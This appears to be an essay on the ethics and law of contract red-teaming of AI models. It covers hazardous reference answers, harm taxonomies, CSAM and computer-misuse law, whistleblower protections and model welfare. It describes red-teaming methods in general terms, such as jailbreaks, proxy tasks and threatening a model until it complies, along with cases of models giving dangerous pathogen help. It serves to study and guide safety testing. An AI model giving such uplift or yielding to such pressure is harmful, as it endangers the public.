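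Biologists face the same uncertainty. Mercor asks its doctoral biologists to mark answers for scientific accuracy, helpfulness and "appropriate handling of sensitive content", and describes the job as making models safer. If the lab trains on the marks for handling, the model may learn when to refuse, but training on the marks for accuracy may teach it to give better answers about pathogens.

Before signing, a contractor should ask whether the lab will train on the work and, if so, which result it will reward. They should also ask whether the vendor can sell the material to someone else. Contractors usually sign away their rights to what they produce, so they can't withdraw it if the lab changes its plans. If the vendor can't or won't answer, the contractor should assume the lab will train on everything.

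### How much danger to write down

Someone has to write the questions that test whether a model gives dangerous help, and someone may also write correct answers to grade the replies against. These reference answers can be more dangerous than anything the model produces, because an expert has checked that they work.

Suppose a model gives a virologist a hazardous procedure that fails at the fourth step. The virologist could write down the correct step, which would complete the procedure, or write only that the fourth step contains an error that an experienced virologist would notice and a beginner would miss. The second note is safer and still gives the lab most of what it needs to know about uplift. It is also the better choice if the lab might train on the comments.

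The argument for writing everything down is that other people need to be able to reproduce the failure and check the rating. Vague reports also make it easier to exaggerate, so a contractor shouldn't simply leave out whatever seems alarming.

A better solution is to limit who can see the details. The contractor could enter them only in a restricted system run by the lab, and use the vendor's ordinary forms and chat channels for the severity rating and a short description. The breach at Mercor shows why vendors should hold as little of this material as possible. Contractors should also ask whether the vendor's monitoring software takes screenshots, because those would expose the details to the vendor anyway.

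Testers can sometimes avoid dangerous material by using a proxy, a harmless task that requires the same skills. For example, a biologist could ask about growing a harmless microbe by a technique that also works on a dangerous one. But a model that helps with the harmless microbe may refuse to discuss the dangerous one, so a proxy tests the model's ability but not its safeguards. The lab needs a separate test of the safeguards, and that test can often end as soon as the model starts to comply.

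Security testers may also face the opposite problem of having to keep quiet about something other people need to know. If a model finds a previously unknown flaw in widely used software, the software's maintainers should hear about it quickly, but an NDA may treat the flaw as the client's secret. Mercor lists experience with responsible vulnerability reporting as an advantage for its security experts. A vendor that values this experience should be willing to state in the contract who will tell the maintainers and by when.

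### Whose idea of harm to apply

A contractor usually receives a harm taxonomy that someone else wrote. Gillespie and colleagues point out that AI companies readily admit their models will produce harmful content but seldom explain how they decide what counts as harmful.

Gillespie and colleagues compare AI companies with early social media platforms, which relied on their own engineers and employees to recognise harm. Moderators worked by the rule of thumb "Feel bad? Take it down". These platforms often underestimated the harms faced by women, ethnic minorities, and gay and transgender people. The researchers fear that AI companies will repeat the mistake, because these companies also define harm internally and adjust the definition as they go.

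They also write that many red teams worry more about "ungrounded, existential risks" than about present harms. This criticism was easier to defend when they made it. OpenAI already takes precautions against GPT-6 Astra helping with biological and chemical threats, so testing for that danger no longer needs a speculative justification. Their broader point still holds, because a taxonomy that covers weapons thoroughly may not cover everyday harms well.

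In one of their own examples, a red teamer plays a user with a history of eating disorders who asks for dieting advice. The user means no harm, so a taxonomy that begins with the user's intent could class the conversation as innocent, but a psychologist might consider the advice dangerous for that person.

The psychologist should still score the answer by the lab's rules. If every expert applied a private standard, the lab couldn't compare their scores, and knowledge of eating disorders doesn't make someone an authority on ethics in general. The psychologist should also report separately that the rules miss a serious harm and describe who would suffer it. Changing the score without explanation would be the worst choice, because the lab would see only that one grader disagreed with the others. An expert who thinks the rules are too strict, for example because they treat ordinary sexual health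 advice as harmful, should do the same.

Labs can get a wider range of views by hiring people from different backgrounds, as the AI ethicist Rumman Chowdhury recommends for subjects such as race, gender and politics. Gillespie and colleagues warn that asking marginalised people to explain their own marginalisation can easily become exploitative. The South Korean experiment showed how painful this kind of testing can be. Contractors aren't obliged to speak for a group they belong to, and those who agree to do so are contributing expertise that the lab should pay for.

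### Where the law stops the tester

Some tests are illegal even if the lab, the vendor and the expert all think they are justified. The clearest case is testing whether an image model can produce child sexual abuse material (CSAM). In many countries, the tester commits a crime if the model produces it.

Mithani (2025), in *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, reported that no U.S. federal protection existed for companies or researchers who test models for this material. Arkansas had an exception for adversarial testing, but it didn't protect testers from federal law. Thorn, a nonprofit that builds child-safety technology, told Mithani that it would do more testing itself if the legal risks were clearer.

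Testers can look for warning signs without creating illegal images. Thorn suggests that a model able to depict both children and adult nudity can probably combine them. Removing pictures of children from the training data may not solve the problem. In early results from an international research team, a model could still produce a new combination, such as a child wearing glasses, after the researchers had filtered out about 94% of the data for a concept such as children. Lawful tests like this can show that a model is risky, but not whether its safeguards would stop a determined offender.

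Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, wants Congress to pass a safe harbour law, which would protect testers from prosecution if they act in good faith and within set limits. She acknowledges that some people in Congress see such a law as a favour to big technology companies. To address the fear that offenders would pose as safety workers, she proposes protecting only people who work for a particular company or have a contract with it.

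That answer might leave out many expert contractors, because their contract is with a data vendor, not the lab. A safe harbour would have to cover subcontractors explicitly or require the lab to register each tester by name. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list that the law firm updated on 3 August, shows only one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which targets the publication of intimate images without consent and is not a safe harbour for testers.

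**The United Kingdom.** Britain has gone further, but its protection isn't automatic. In its *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025), the Home Office said that companies were legally blocked from testing for this material or faced significant legal risk if they tried. Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* therefore lets ministers make regulations that give authorised testers a defence. Ministers can charge fees, attach conditions and make breaking a condition an offence punishable by a fine.

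The power took effect on 29 June 2026, but by early December there was no sign that ministers had used it. Until they make the regulations and authorise a tester, the section protects nobody. The government has said it could authorise AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, which finds abuse images online and works to remove them. The act doesn't settle whether a lab's authorisation would also cover a contractor hired through a vendor, so contractors should ask for written proof that it covers them.

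The defence could also matter to people who test only text, because it can cover the offence of possessing a "paedophile manual", meaning any item that contains advice on sexually abusing children. A chatbot's answer could be such an item if a tester saved it. Existing law has a defence for people with a legitimate reason to possess one, but a contractor shouldn't assume a court would agree that a vendor's project qualifies.

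The children's charity NSPCC wants the government to make testing compulsory, according to The Independent's *Law change set to allow AI testing*. The Internet Watch Foundation received 426 reports of AI-generated abuse material in the first ten months of 2025, up from 199 in the same period of 2024. This rise supports the case for more testing, though a small number of trained and authorised people could do it without involving the wider contractor market.

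In *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers*, Mojica-Hanke and Goger (2026) examined a series of scenarios under German law and found that the people responsible for a model, including independent developers and researchers, may face criminal liability when a user generates CSAM with it. A red teamer who types the prompt is closer to the position of the user, who commits the main offence.

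A contractor should therefore never try to generate this material on a project manager's instructions alone. It can still appear by accident, and the Tech Coalition advises companies to decide in advance what testers should do if it does. In the United States, companies report such content to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. The coalition has produced a template for reporting that an image came from a test, so the police don't look for a suspect or victim who may not exist. Before starting, a contractor should know whom to contact at any hour and whether the monitoring software would save a copy of the image.

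**Computer-misuse law.** The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prohibits accessing computers without authorisation. A contract with a lab can authorise an expert to attack the lab's model, but not anyone else's computer. Mercor's vulnerability tasks largely avoid this problem because the expert works on an isolated copy of the software. The risk is greater if the expert tests a coding agent with internet access, since the agent might attack a real system by mistake. The expert should ask the lab to block the agent's access to any address it isn't authorised to test.

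In 2022 the US Justice Department adopted a policy of not charging people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. The policy is reassuring, but a later administration could withdraw it, and it doesn't stop a company from suing.

Experts who test a model without its developer's permission, as Trajectory Labs' contractor might have to, are in a weaker position. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* notes that companies' policies don't allow researchers to jailbreak ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, even to assess threats to national security. In March 2024, over 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbour for outside testers. Without that protection, a developer could close the tester's account or take legal action. A contractor on such a project should ask whether each developer has agreed to the test and, if not,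 who would pay for a lawyer.

Copyright law is a smaller concern. American officials refused to exempt AI researchers from a ban on bypassing digital locks, but their reasoning suggested that the researchers' techniques don't violate the ban. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* welcomes that reasoning.

### When the lab ignores a finding

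Suppose a contractor reports that a model gives dangerous help with a pathogen, hears nothing back, and then sees the lab release the model. The contractor has signed an NDA and may never learn what happened to the report.

A contractor has good reasons to hesitate before telling anyone else. The lab may have added a filter that the contractor can't see, or another expert may have shown that the answer wouldn't work. Publishing a jailbreak can also help the people the safeguards were meant to stop. The number of failures can be misleading without the number of attempts. The Tech Coalition gives the example of 500 harmful answers, which mean something very different in 1,000 attempts than in 10 million. A contractor who saw only their own share of the attempts may not know the total.

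The case for speaking up is strongest when the lab has told the public something the contractor knows is false, or when the danger is grave and the lab won't say whether it has fixed the problem. An NDA protects the lab's legitimate secrets, such as its methods and plans, but it shouldn't stop a contractor from revealing that the lab has misled people about a risk to their lives.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. It requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and protects some people who report problems. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* concludes that contractors are not covered, although labs often rely on them for red teaming. Organisations that evaluate models get no protection from retaliation either.

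Until the bill's final weeks, the whistleblower protections in California's AI safety law covered contractors. A state Assembly committee described an earlier version as protecting "employees and contractors of large developers". According to San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, lawmakers removed contractors when they replaced dozens of lines between 2 and 5 September. An expert panel convened by the governor had recommended in June that the law cover contractors.

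Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrower version. He said that if the bill protected too many people, more of them might use it unfairly against the companies, which also wanted to keep their trade secrets. This is a reasonable concern about public disclosure, but a weak reason to deny protection to someone who reports privately to the state's attorney general. Federal laws on aviation, cars and railways already protect contractors who report safety hazards.

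Employee status would help some contractors more than others. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that people who work full-time for one company on long contracts could argue in court that they are employees. A tester on a three-week project doesn't fit that description well, though the ABC test might make them an employee of the vendor. Either contractor would probably have to win the argument after losing the work.

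The law covers an employee in a safety role who reports a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident. A virologist's evidence that a model gives expert help with a biological weapon could qualify, but a penetration tester's evidence that a model helps criminals break into hospitals would not, because the law counts cyberattacks only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight.

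As the Institute for Law & AI explains, any employee can report a breach of SB 53 itself, and SB 53 forbids large developers to publish materially false statements about catastrophic risk. San Francisco Public Press is therefore too pessimistic when it says that, apart from predicted catastrophes, employees can report safety problems only after someone has been injured or killed. But the penalty for retaliation is no more than $10,000, though a worker can also sue for damages. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), a law firm's note for employers, advises companies that work with major AI developers, which would include data vendors, to review their contracts too.

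New York's general whistleblower law is broader. It covers contractors and protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if nobody has broken a law. Federal trade-secret law also lets contractors disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law. This protects them from liability for the disclosure, but it doesn't require a vendor to offer them another project.

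The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive protects employees, self-employed people, and people who work for contractors, subcontractors and suppliers. Workers who break a confidentiality agreement to report a breach are not liable if they reasonably believe the report is necessary to reveal it. The directive also protects relatives who might suffer retaliation, as the Institute for Law & AI notes. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, extends these protections to people who report violations of the act.

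The directive covers only breaches of EU law in listed areas, so it may not help a contractor who reports a danger that involves no such breach. Each member state applies it through its own law, and an American tester working for an American vendor may have no claim under any of these laws.

Whatever the law, a contractor should first put the finding and its severity in writing and ask the vendor to confirm that it reached the lab. If nothing happens, the contractor should contact the lab directly, where the contract allows it, and then a lawyer. A report to a regulator should explain what the model can do and how the contractor knows, but leave out the working prompt unless the regulator has a secure way to receive it. Going to the press is a last resort, and even then the contractor can describe the danger without explaining how to reproduce it.

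Labs could make most of these steps unnecessary. SB 53 already requires the largest developers to run an anonymous reporting channel for employees in safety roles and to update them monthly on their reports. A lab could open the same channel to vendors' contractors at little cost. Vendors could add a sentence to their NDAs saying that nothing in them prevents contractors from reporting to a public authority.

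### Whether a tester owes the model anything

A red teamer may spend hours insulting, threatening or deceiving a model, which raises the question of whether this can wrong the model. Nobody knows whether today's models have experiences that matter morally. A model's complaints are poor evidence of such experiences, because it learned from human writing how people express distress.

In 2025 Valen Tagliabue and Leonard Dung looked for better evidence about the welfare of language models by comparing the preferences the models stated with the choices they made in a virtual environment. The two often matched, but the models' answers about their own welfare changed when the researchers reworded the questions. Tagliabue and Dung were unsure whether they had measured welfare at all.

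This uncertainty justifies a modest precaution, though not an end to red teaming, which can prevent serious harm to people. Once a tester has recorded that threats make a model comply, they can stop threatening it, since there is nothing to gain from continuing. Stopping may also be better for the tester, because the risk of moral injury comes partly from acting cruelly, even towards something that may not feel it.
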